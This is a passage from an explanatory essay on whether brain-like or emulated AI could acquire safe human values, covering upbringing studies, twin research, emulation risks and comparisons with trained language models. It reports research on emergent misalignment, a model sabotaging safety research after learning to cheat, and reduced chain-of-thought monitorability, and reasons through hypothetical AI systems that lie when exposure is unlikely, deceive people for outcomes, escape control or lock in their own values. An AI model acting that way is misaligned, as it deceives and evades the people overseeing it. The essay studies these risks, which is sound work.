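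Yudkowsky thinks children assemble their moral sense from a list of innate parts. He points out that people are better at spotting cheats than at solving logically identical puzzles about letters and numbers, which suggests that evolution built in something specific to cheating. He roughly estimates that about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome are available to specify the brain's wiring. An adult brain holds far more information than that, so most of its content must come from experience, but 7.5 megabytes is plenty for a list of parts.

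Alexander then asked why engineers couldn't study how evolution implemented human morality and build AIs the same way. Yudkowsky answered that this wouldn't work with anything like the current way of training neural networks, which differs too much from evolution followed by a childhood. His answer applies less to a machine that copies the brain's learning method and drives, although he said he doubted future approaches too.

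Byrnes proposes, in a formula he admits is oversimplified, that suitable social drives plus suitable life experience should produce a machine with prosocial values. He suggests that experience alone is not enough, since a rock raised in a loving family would not acquire such values. Jilk and colleagues, who favour a human-like upbringing, would also install the drives first.

Byrnes suspects that a loving family would work as the second ingredient but may be impractical. A simulated brain running 1,000 times faster than a real one could live through 20 years in about a week. But 5,000 hours of conversation with human parents at normal speed would take seven months, and a rival company could skip those conversations. He wonders whether the system could learn mostly by watching videos, which its makers could speed up and label to show which people deserve admiration.

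### After childhood

Even if a company's choice of a good childhood gave a brain-copied AI human values, the AI would presumably keep learning after it left home, as people do. Byrnes thinks it would gradually adopt whatever ways of thinking and acting best suited its reward function in the world around it. As a first approximation, he advises makers to ignore the childhood and ask what goals the system will have after years in the real world.

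*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* adds that parents have surprisingly little control even during childhood. They can't read a child's thoughts, so their praise is poorly aimed, and the child may not enjoy it anyway. A child who finds defiance rewarding might get that reward 3,000 times a day and praise only a few times. The makers of a brain copy could aim their rewards better than parents, but only if they could read its thoughts.

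The earlier calculation about taking and sharing shows how a childhood can wear off. Suppose the system has no concern for others, so taking is worth 10 to it and sharing is worth 6. Its parents add praise worth 6 whenever it shares. Its estimates settle at 12 for sharing and 10 for taking, and it shares. Then it leaves home and the praise stops. With the same learning rule as before and $\alpha$ set to 0.1, its estimate for sharing after $n$ unpraised occasions is

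$$Q(\text{share}) = 6 + 6 \times 0.9^n.$$

After four occasions this is 9.94, and the system starts taking.

The effect of punishment can last much longer. If, instead of praising sharing, the parents impose a penalty of 6 for taking, the estimates settle at 4 for taking and 6 for sharing. Once the system leaves home, taking is worth 10 again, but a system that always shares will never learn this. Alexander's five-year-old is in this situation. If the system tries taking on one occasion in a hundred, its estimate for taking will pass its estimate for sharing after about four tries, or about 400 occasions. A system that plans ahead might not need to try taking at all, since it could work out that nobody is there to punish it.

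A social drive would make the good behaviour last. In the earlier example, the system shared because it gave the other person's payoff a weight of 0.5. With that same weight, it would keep sharing after it left home, even if nobody praised or punished it.

Byrnes thinks people mostly keep learning after childhood, because moving house, changing jobs and falling in love give them chances to try new ways of living. Childhood accents and some phobias persist, but whole societies have changed their minds about gay marriage. He also gives reasons why childhood might matter more for a machine. It could take irreversible actions soon after its upbringing, before its early values had time to change. It could also edit its own code to make those values permanent, which would be good only if its makers had given it the right ones.

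### Apes, orphans and twins

In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son Donald, treating the two as alike as they could. Gua did better than Donald on many early tests but never learned to speak. Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from infancy and trained her intensively, and she learned to say about four words. These studies measured skills more than values, but they support Yudkowsky's point that the same home affects different learners differently. They can't show that social drives make the difference, because chimpanzees also have smaller brains and poorer control of their voices. Byrnes mentions stories of wolves and chimpanzees that grew up in loving human homes and later tore people's limbs off. These stories are more relevant to the worry about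 values, but they are only anecdotes.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project compared human children raised in different ways. Starting in 2001, researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to trained foster families and which would receive the usual care. The draw prevented foster families from picking the friendliest toddlers, which would have made foster care look better than it was. The researchers also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own parents.

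Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed the children at 12 for callous and unemotional traits, which can be an early sign of psychopathy. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that children from the institutions had significantly more of these traits than children who had never lived in one. The effect of foster care is less clear. According to the review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, the two randomised groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but children in usual care were 7.20 times more likely than those in foster care to score above a cut-off. Perhaps foster care mainly helped the children at greatest risk. But the trial was small, so a few more or fewer children above the cut-off could change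 that ratio a lot.

Foster care helped boys more than girls. The benefit for boys seemed to come from how sensitively caregivers responded to their distress at age three and a half; the caregivers' warmth did not explain it. If that is right, telling a machine's makers to raise it lovingly would be rather vague advice.

The comparison probably understates the harm of staying in an institution, because the researchers did not prevent children in usual care from leaving. By about age 12, children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Psychiatric News' *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* reports other lasting benefits of foster care, with higher IQ scores and less mental illness across two decades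 of assessments.

A separate study followed 165 Romanian children whom British families adopted after early lives in severely depriving institutions. It wasn't a randomised trial, but hardly any children left the institutions before the government fell in 1989, so adoptive parents had little chance to skew the results by choosing which children to take. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, children who had spent more than six months in the institutions often had difficulties that persisted into adulthood, including problems with attention and unusually indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) found that recovery varied widely and that children who received psychological therapy or special educational support tended to improve more.

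These children presumably began with ordinary human drives, so their difficulties support the second half of Byrnes's formula. A machine with perfect social drives could still turn out badly if it had a terrible childhood. The adoptees' difficulties are also evidence against a strict version of his advice to forget about childhood, which he calls oversimplified. But much of the lasting harm was to attention and social behaviour, so deprivation may have altered how the children's brains developed without teaching them particular values. Neither study shows what a good foster home would do for a learner without human drives.

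Twin studies look at smaller differences between homes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, and $r_I$ and $r_F$ are the correlations between identical and fraternal twins on some trait, a simple estimate is

$$\text{genes} = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad \text{shared upbringing} = 2r_F - r_I.$$

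If the correlation were 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 40% of the differences between people and shared upbringing for 20%. The other 40% would come from whatever makes identical twins raised together differ, including measurement error. The real figures for antisocial behaviour are similar. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed about 41% of the differences to genes, 16% to shared environment and 43% to the rest. Adoption studies are a useful check because adopted children share a home with their new families but not genes.

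Byrnes thinks such results fit his theory. If people differ genetically in their reward functions and keep learning throughout life, their personalities should end up suiting those reward functions more than their parents' wishes. But genes can also affect behavior indirectly. For example, someone small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people and may learn to be anxious without any gene specifically for anxiety.

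The percentages also describe only differences between people. If every house in a village has a roof, roofs explain none of the differences in how damp the houses are, even though they keep every house drier. Nearly everyone in these studies had both human drives and a human upbringing. The twin evidence therefore suggests that choosing a slightly better family for a humanlike machine wouldn't change it much, but it can't be used to determine whether the machine could do without either the family or the drives.

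### Learning from human text

Language models are a partial test of whether a learner can pick up human values without human drives. They learn mainly by predicting what people write, and companies then train them to act as helpful assistants. They can discuss moral dilemmas sensibly and usually refuse to help with serious crimes. So Cannell seems to be right that a learner can acquire detailed knowledge of what people value just by learning to predict them. It is harder to say how strongly that knowledge affects what the models do.

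In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training could alter a model's conduct broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained language models to write code with security flaws without being asked to and without telling the user. Some of the models then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects or declared that AI should enslave humanity. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The effect seems to have depended on what the behaviour implied about the character of whoever wrote the code.

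Researchers at OpenAI later found that a pattern of activity inside a model helped to control the effect. The pattern was associated with villainous characters in the model's training text. They could largely reverse the bad behaviour with a small amount of further training on good examples. In another experiment that year, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model became more likely to sabotage AI safety research after it learned to cheat on programming tasks.

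People who learn to cut corners at work don't usually start wanting to enslave humanity, so values learned from people may not be as shallow as a pessimist might conclude. A little training may be enough to switch a language model between characters because it has learned to imitate a huge range of them. A well-raised brain copy with a single life history might have no malicious character to switch to, even after learning a few bad habits at work. If it had social drives, they would keep rewarding it for kindness.

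The optimistic inference, that good parenting could work on a brain copy because a little good training can restore a language model's good behavior, is no stronger. OpenAI's researchers were bringing back a helpful character that the model had already learned, and a copied cortex with invented rewards might never have had one. The copy would also keep learning from those rewards, whereas most language models stop learning when their training ends. A more direct test would raise two brain-like learners in the same way, one with social drives and one without, and compare their behavior after the upbringing ended. No one yet has a learner capable enough to make the result informative.

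## Whether human-like values would make the system safe

If researchers raised two such learners, and the one with social drives was still considerate years after its upbringing ended, its makers might announce that it had human values. That claim could mean several things, and not all of them would make the system safe.

### Three meanings of "human values"

A machine with human-like values would want the sorts of things people want, such as company, comfort, respect and sometimes revenge. A gangster who adores his children and murders his rivals has human-like values. Knowing that a machine has such values would therefore rule out its being a paperclip maximiser, but it could still be willing to kill people, as the gangster is.

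A more demanding claim is that the machine has values most people would endorse. Even if it did, we could trust it with great power only if it would keep behaving well when nobody could stop it. A village doctor might be honest, kind and fair, and her neighbours might approve of her values, but it doesn't follow that they should make her ruler of the world for life. Her record is limited evidence of how she would behave with that much power, because her patients could always complain or go elsewhere.

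Power also makes small disagreements matter more. If a doctor thinks nobody should drink alcohol, her patients can ignore her, but a ruler with the same opinion could ban it. *Bounded Alignment* argues that expecting an AI's values to suit everyone is as unrealistic as expecting a person's to. So even a machine with admirable values would have some that many people reject, and it matters whether those people could still overrule it.

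### Inside and outside the human range

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that the case for trusting a machine with human-like social drives depends on how closely it resembles people. The easy argument for its safety applies only if the machine is within the human range in every respect. Otherwise, the argument is harder and requires a theory of how drives and experience produce moral intuitions.

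The easy argument implies only that the AI will act as some person would in its position, and people vary a great deal. Byrnes himself notes that some people are helping to make AI safe while others are making the problem worse. There is also very little evidence about how anyone behaves with overwhelming power and no rivals.

Byrnes expects the hard argument to be necessary for any real system, because the system would be outside the human range in at least a few ways, including speed and size. If a brain-copied AI thought 1,000 times faster than we do, a minute's wait for a person's answer would feel like nearly 17 hours. Byrnes also doesn't know whether the greater intelligence of a larger brain would change a system's motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and motives in people: the mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and good, while the physicist William Shockley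 was brilliant and, in his view, awful. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to extend it far beyond the human range.

A machine without a human body might never be hungry, grow old or have relatives, and these experiences shape much of what people care about. It could copy itself, so it might take the loss of one copy much more lightly than we take a death. It could also edit its own program far more easily than we can edit our brains. Testing it in a sealed environment and inspecting its internal activity would provide some evidence about the effects of these differences, but Byrnes doubts that would be enough.

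### Whom the system would care about

A system with an excellent copy of human sympathy could still direct it at the wrong things. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but many cases fall in between. Some people care about the feelings of flies. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them because her friends do.

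In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that the AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or that it might look after teddy bears with resources that could have helped someone. He also speculates that what human social drives respond to has changed over time. People in ancient Mesopotamia fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other statues, and Byrnes suggests that realistic images seemed alive to adults there until a gradual cultural change around 1300–800 BC. If he is right, copying the drives would not determine what they respond to.

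As a practical remedy, he proposes tuning the AI's sympathy to people in particular, using the good detectors for human faces and speech that engineers can already build. He would leave animals out because, he argues, most people want animals treated well when that requires no sacrifice. Anyone who thinks animals should be treated well even at some sacrifice will object to leaving them out. The detectors might also fail to respond to people whom the system knows only as numbers in a spreadsheet, which is probably how a powerful system would know most of the people it affects.

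### Decency and the chance of exposure

When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. This made him wonder whether decency depends on the possibility of being caught. He presents the question as an argument between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist.

According to the pessimist, the wish for approval makes people cooperate because others of similar power can catch and shame them. A superintelligent system could think of lies nobody would ever detect. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

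A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a lie would gain the system $g$, exposure would cost it $c$, and the probability of exposure is $p$. If fear of exposure is its only reason for honesty, it lies whenever

$$g > pc.$$

With a gain of 10 and a cost of 100, the system is honest when $p$ is 0.2, because the expected cost is 20. When $p$ is 0.01, the expected cost is only 1, so it lies. But suppose lying also hurts its pride by an amount $h$, whether or not anyone finds out. It then lies only if

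$$g > pc + h.$$

If $h$ is 15, it won't tell this lie even when exposure is impossible.

The optimist thinks people have something like $h$, because they care how they would look to Jesus or a favourite cartoon character, and nobody plans to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes finds that he dreads being exposed as a liar even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, but hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

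The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, since people's behavior deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need such contact, engineers might find out why and build a system that doesn't. Byrnes himself concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system acquires them in the right way, as he thinks he acquired his own pride in honesty.

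Another possible difficulty for the optimist in this model is that power increases what the system can gain by lying, as well as reducing the chance of exposure. Pride worth 15 prevents a lie worth 10 but not one worth 1,000, so the system's pride would have to withstand temptations that its makers could never safely create in a test.

Fear of exposure is a poor substitute for pride as a way to make an AI safe. Byrnes warns that a ruthless system with this fear would simply wait for a better plan. One reader of his notes is more hopeful about a different kind of caution, in which the system gains very little from extra resources once it has a modest amount. Suppose it values an amount $x$ of resources at $1 - e^{-x}$. A guaranteed 3 units are worth about 0.95 to it, while a 90% chance of owning the universe is worth at most 0.9, so it takes the 3 units. This could make a system trustworthy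 for some purposes without human values. Byrnes objects that if its makers ask how to stop somebody else's dangerous AI, the system could collect its resources by giving advice that merely sounds good. It might even decide that escaping and dealing with the rival itself was safer.

### Whether power changes people

AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* repeats the familiar claim that power has tended to corrupt people. Many rulers have been cruel, but that may be because the people most likely to abuse power are also the most eager to rule. If so, the makers of an emulation could pick someone modest to copy, but if power itself makes people cruel, a modest person might not be safe either.

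Experiments can separate the two by giving power to people at random. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power over someone and others to recall someone having power over them, then asked everyone to draw an E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that power makes people less inclined to take another person's point of view. But Charles Ebersole and colleagues did not find the effect when they repeated one of the experiments from Galinsky's paper at about 20 universities for a project published in 2016.

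Remembering power for a few minutes is a weak substitute for having it. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported games in which leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could pay themselves more by making the group as a whole poorer, and they did so more often if they had more followers or more options. In a second experiment, the more honest participants behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

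This is better evidence than the drawings that power changes conduct, though the stakes were small and the games were short. It also suggests that a few early tests of an emulation's good character might be misleading. Nobody can run the most important experiment, which would give someone permanent power over everybody else.

### When outcomes override honesty

Byrnes's third worry is that a system's concern for outcomes might gradually override its concern for behaving well. Taken to an extreme, sympathy becomes a wish to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. Pride in respecting norms restrains this wish, but the pessimist fears that the system would change the norms a little at a time until people accepted hedonium. It could do this without breaking a rule at any step, and perhaps without consciously intending to.

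The optimist asks why the system's virtuous side should be so short-sighted, when it could notice the pattern and disapprove. He argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful system could plan ahead. The pessimist calls this inconsistent, because the optimist first praised the virtuous motives for not pursuing outcomes and now wants them to monitor outcomes. The optimist replies that someone can take pride both in acting well today and in being a good influence on the future. Many people do, but that doesn't show how they will act when the two conflict.

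The optimist also argues that sympathy has no effect when it is extremely weak and overwhelms everything else when it is extremely strong, so there should be settings in between where it does some good without taking over. The pessimist more or less accepts this but points out that nobody knows what those settings are. Byrnes thinks the problem is solvable in principle, but that the balance could easily be wrong in a real system.

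The right setting might also change as the system became more powerful. Suppose it values an improvement in one person's happiness at 0.001, and deceiving people to achieve it would cause a loss of pride worth 15. It wouldn't deceive anyone to help ten people, since the gain is only 0.01. If the same deception could help eight billion people, the gain would be eight million, which far outweighs the loss of pride. Human sympathy may be less dangerous because it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people involved. Engineers who corrected that apparent flaw could make the system more impartial but also more willing to override people for their own good.

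### Exact copies of people

A whole brain emulation of a decent person would fit the easy argument better than any other machine, at least when it first started running. But Byrnes thinks emulations share some of the dangers of other brain-like AI, particularly those from power imbalances and new technology.

Other dangers depend more on the world around the emulation than on its character. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Scanning early would increase the number of emulations at the start. They also attach great importance to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but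 it could destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it. They tentatively favour open research, which would be safer if computers are secure and possibly more dangerous if they are not.

The cost of running the first emulations would limit their power. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at no more than about five times human speed. At roughly $175 million to $700 million a year for each copy, running a million of them would be too expensive at first. These figures are guesses about a technology that does not exist, and the price of computing would probably fall.

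Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that once emulations were cheap to copy, an employer could save one at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply productivity several times. Many emulations would object to deletion, but some might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

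Selection of this kind could change the values of a population without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 1% of emulations accept deletion, and their numbers grow 5% faster than the others' in each round of copying. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of willing emulations to unwilling ones is

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.05^n,$$

which passes 1 after 95 rounds. The willing emulations would then be the majority, even if every original person was decent and every copy was accurate. Shulman adds that they might be more willing to start wars. A strike that destroyed 90% of the attacker's own population would be a catastrophe for people who care about their individual survival. For a superorganism that could soon replace its lost members, it might be an acceptable price.

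Copying could also keep values stable. If a government replaced each official with a fresh copy after a short period of work, no official's values would have time to change. Shulman notes that such a government could protect a liberal democracy or maintain a permanent tyranny. The method preserves whatever values the saved copy has, so a mistake in choosing whom to copy would be very hard to correct.

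### Values that drift

Emulations might want to improve themselves, and might have little choice if their rivals do. Shulman expects intense competition to spread alterations that raise productivity even if they also risk insanity or a change of values. One crude method would be to make many copies with small random changes, keep the cleverest and repeat. This requires no understanding of how the brain works, so nobody would know what else the changes had done.

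The system that shared did so because it gave the other person's payoff a weight $w$ of 0.5. It would have taken everything if $w$ had been below about 0.31. If each round of improvement also moved $w$ up or down by 0.05 at random, three rounds couldn't bring $w$ below 0.31, but after 100 rounds the probability that it was below 0.31 would be about 38%. The probability would be higher if copies with a lower $w$ were also slightly more productive.

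Long pauses between rounds would give each improved generation time to look for a safer method, but the emulations who volunteered might not have the patience for them. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so a volunteer would have to accept the creation of many damaged copies of herself. The most cautious and compassionate people would probably refuse.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thinks it may help people build safe AI. Shulman advises choosing the first emulations carefully, testing them and cultivating benevolent characters in them, so that whatever develops later stays closer to human values.

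Byrnes sees a dilemma in whether to lock an emulation's values in place. If its makers lock in the belief that torture is wrong, they risk preventing moral progress and making the system brittle, because the concepts in that belief may stop fitting a world with radically different technology. If they lock in nothing, they can't predict what goals the system will eventually have. Byrnes mostly favours leaving values open, since humanity already lives that way, and hopes the system would use its foresight to protect the values it cared about.

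### The standard for people and animals

If even people can't meet a strict standard of safety, the standard may be wrong. In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai argues that people should aim for behaviour that is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects, and should not expect complete alignment from any artificial general intelligence. We expect roughly the same of well-behaved people and trained animals.

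Minai's main reason is that usefulness and obedience conflict. A robot waiter would be useless if it asked for instructions whenever something unexpected happened. To manage alone, it would need imagination, independence and the ability to keep learning, and these would also let it deceive and disobey people. He recommends giving such systems more animal-like designs and drives, so that they and people can understand one another. He would also teach them values in stages from the beginning, as parents teach children to control tantrums before they are big enough to do much damage. He accepts that this could still fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people.

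This is a sensible reply to anyone who demands proof that a brain-copied AI will never misbehave, because nobody can provide such proof for a human surgeon or pilot either. But we tolerate lapses in people partly because each person can do only limited harm. Suppose a person makes an unacceptable choice in one of every 10,000 important decisions. If she makes ten important decisions a day, she will have a lapse about once in three years. If 10,000 copies of her ran at five times human speed, they would make 500,000 of these decisions and have about 50 lapses every day. The copies might also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas different people's mistakes are more likely to be independent.

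Minai imagines a future with millions or billions of very different artificial agents, which would make simultaneous mistakes less likely, but he doesn't claim that this would make the agents safe. He writes that if they became much more intelligent than people, we might be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

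## Whether brain-copied AI is less safe than the alternatives

Minai's comparison with chimpanzees would apply to any machine much more intelligent than its makers, whether or not they copied it from a brain. So a brain-copied AI could be dangerous but no less safe than what people would otherwise build. According to the later version of the wiki entry, though, it is less safe than both whole brain emulation and de novo AI. Bostrom makes a fuller case for that ranking in *The strategic picture*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

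### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's curve

Bostrom asks us to suppose that whole brain emulation would be the best outcome, de novo AI the second best and brain-copied AI the worst. He expected emulation research to spill over into brain-copied AI, so a government that funded such research to get the best outcome might get the worst instead. He calls such a link a "technology coupling". He thinks this one is plausible partly because AI researchers have borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour before. Reinforcement learning, for example, was inspired by behaviourist psychology.

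Later in the chapter, he gives two reasons for ranking brain-copied AI last. The first, which his school-exam comparison illustrates, is that copying takes less understanding than building from nothing. The second is that a brain-copied AI, unlike an emulation, "would not have human motivations by default".

Each reason supports ranking brain-copied AI below only one of the alternatives. Bostrom accepts that an emulation's makers might not understand how it thinks either, so the case for emulations depends on their inheriting decent motives. De novo AI doesn't have human motivations by default, so the case for it depends on its designers understanding what they build. The full ranking requires both. Even then, it holds only on average, since Bostrom has no doubt that some de novo designs are less safe than some brain-copied ones.

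He is much less sure that emulation is safer than de novo AI. We know what human minds can do, but not how one would respond to changes meant to make it more intelligent. Emulation might also be only a first step. De novo AI would eventually be more powerful, so people who survived the arrival of emulations would still have to survive that of de novo AI.

Eth agrees with Bostrom about which kind is worst but would rather have emulation first. He argues that expected safety, plotted against similarity to a human brain, forms a J-shaped curve. De novo AI is at the left end. Safety falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It rises steeply close to an exact copy, because the copy has human values, and ends higher than it started. Brain-copied AI is at the bottom of the J. The curve illustrates Eth's reasoning and is not based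 on data.

Eth's case for emulation depends partly on the idea that the first emulations could work on making de novo AI safe. He doubts that they would take over, because the world already has billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none has done so. Bostrom calculates that if a team had a six-month lead and ran emulations at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 50,000 years of thinking time. But Eth also considers the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an emulation economy in which employers copy whichever workers are most profitable. Those workers might be unusually careful and patient, but fierce competition might lead their firms to treat safeguards as a luxury.

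### How exact a copy must be

The first emulations will contain errors, so the comparison with brain-copied AI depends on how many errors a copy can have before it falls to the bottom of the curve. Bostrom warns that capturing a person's values might require very high fidelity, but Eth expects minor errors to be tolerable because brains are resilient to small disturbances.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose decent behaviour depends on 20 features of a brain, and the makers copy each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the copy is safe only when all 20 are right, then

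$$P(\text{safe}) = q^{20}.$$

This is 36% when $q$ is 0.95 and 82% when $q$ is 0.99, which is the sort of steep rise that Eth draws. If de novo AI has a 60% chance of being safe, the copy is the better choice only when $q$ is above about 0.975. Now suppose the copy can tolerate any two mistakes:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}(1-q)^k q^{20-k}.$$

When $q$ is 0.95, the probability is now 92% instead of 36%, and the copy does better than de novo AI when $q$ is above about 0.89.

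The evidence on tolerance is mixed. Prairie voles can form pair bonds without the oxytocin receptor, but the two patients with early prefrontal damage never acquired ordinary moral understanding. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is probably too optimistic. A scanner that can't detect a particular neuropeptide will miss it in every neuron. The resulting copy might be 99% accurate by some measure and still lack a whole kind of signal, which could affect it more like a strong drug than like the scattered loss of a few cells. Resilience to small random damage is weak evidence that a brain would tolerate a missing signal of this kind.

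Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. This is an advantage over de novo AI, because nobody has comparable experience diagnosing artificial minds. But clinicians' methods come from work with human patients, so they would work best on a copy that was already close to human. A badly distorted copy could have problems that no psychiatrist has seen.

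So emulation deserves to rank above brain-copied AI only if it is accurate enough, and nobody knows how accurate it must be. A less accurate version would have the same weakness as brain-copied AI, even if its makers called it an emulation.

### Whether de novo AI has a clean design

The ranking also depends on the makers of de novo AI understanding its design. In his shorter 2014 article, Bostrom hoped that developers working from first principles could prove theorems about how their system would behave as it became more intelligent.

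The leading AI systems of late 2026, by contrast, are large neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and no line of their code specifies their goals. If anything, they are closer to the genetic algorithms that Bostrom also criticized, in which computing power makes up for a lack of insight.

For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This capability doesn't show what the model's goals are, but it makes a mistake about them much more dangerous.

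One way to check such a model's goals is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this kind of monitoring works substantially less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's model card as finding the decline "across most output token lengths". If Astra has bad goals, someone who reads its reasoning is therefore less likely to notice them, though the decline isn't evidence that it has them.

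On 22 September, OpenAI noted in Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Improving a test is good practice, but OpenAI was still revising how it measures the model's alignment nearly three weeks after release, which is far from having a proof of how the model will behave.

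The complaint that "its goals are unknown" therefore also applies to the main existing kind of de novo AI. Bostrom asks whether brain-copied AI is worse than "the kind of AI that would otherwise have been built", and at present that means a trained network. Brain-copied AI would compare badly with the clean design he hoped for, which someone may yet build.

A brain-copied AI might still be less safe than a trained network. Language models do part of their reasoning in words, most of them stop learning when training ends, and auditors have practised searching them for hidden objectives. A brain-copied AI might have none of these advantages. If Byrnes is right that known reward functions tend to produce ruthless agents, that tendency is a stronger reason than unknown goals to rank a brain-copied AI below a language model. It would also count against a de novo system that learned mainly from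 reward.

Eth thinks the makers of brain-copied AI would need a better conceptual understanding of the brain than the makers of an emulation, who would need more knowledge of its details. This is a point in favor of brain-copied AI. It also fits Byrnes's dismissal of copying without understanding and counts against Bostrom's picture of the engineers. But it would not give brain-copied AI much advantage over trained networks, because AI companies wrote their own training methods and already understand them.

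### The case against emulation research

Even if a full emulation would be safer than either alternative, funding research towards one does harm unless the research succeeds completely, according to the 2026 essay that warned against filling gaps in a copy with trained parts. In the essay's view, a true emulation would be a great help to humanity, because the person in the computer could become more intelligent and then find a way to prevent a disaster with other AI. It objects to what researchers would produce along the way.

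Some parts of a brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will learn to copy the easy parts long before they can copy a whole person. A system also probably needs fewer accurate parts to be useful than to be decent. AI companies are good at finding uses for partial ideas, and they could combine a copied learning method with their own training to produce a system that is powerful but not very human. The author concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

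A team could try to avoid this by working in secret until it finished, but the author doubts that such a large and difficult project could stay secret long enough. Another option is to copy only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes through which neurons learn. That would keep the learning method away from AI companies, but the copy might resemble a person for only about 30 seconds. It could not form lasting memories or new concepts, and the author expects it to be about as useful as today's language models.

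Another suggestion, from a reader of the essay, was to begin with flies and mice, since an emulated mouse is unlikely to take over the world. The author replied that somebody else could take the mouse's emulated cortex, enlarge it and train it. The reader also argued that a leak would hardly matter because AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. But people want an emulation because they expect it to do something important that existing AI can't. The author answered that the project must therefore put that ability into a computer at some point, and others could copy it. This is a good reply unless the ability appears only when all the parts of a brain work together, and nobody knows whether that is the case.

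The essay's prediction has little historical support. Bostrom can list several AI techniques with roots in biology, but the essay's author has the impression that few ideas have moved from neuroscience to AI, and thinks this is because neuroscientists have managed to copy so little of the brain so far. Flourish has reportedly raised half a billion dollars, which at least shows that investors would pay for a useful brain mechanism if someone found one.

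### Judging projects separately

Byrnes partly agrees. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would weakly guess that it was harmful on balance. But he objects to judging such varied work by its label. As in his case for mapping the hypothalamus, he separates work on innate drives from work on how the cortex learns. People can build a powerful system without choosing its reward function well. He thinks this is why most AI researchers ignore the question of how to choose one, and why nobody will find the answer unless they look for it deliberately.

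The author doubts that people can make this distinction reliably. Others have claimed to accept slightly faster AI progress in exchange for a large gain in safety, with bad results, and the organisations that funded them could not tell in advance which projects would do harm. The author compares this to a used-car lot that probably has a good car somewhere on it, where a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. A project that aimed at a human emulation would also have to map the cortex along with the hypothalamus, so it could not limit itself to the safer part.

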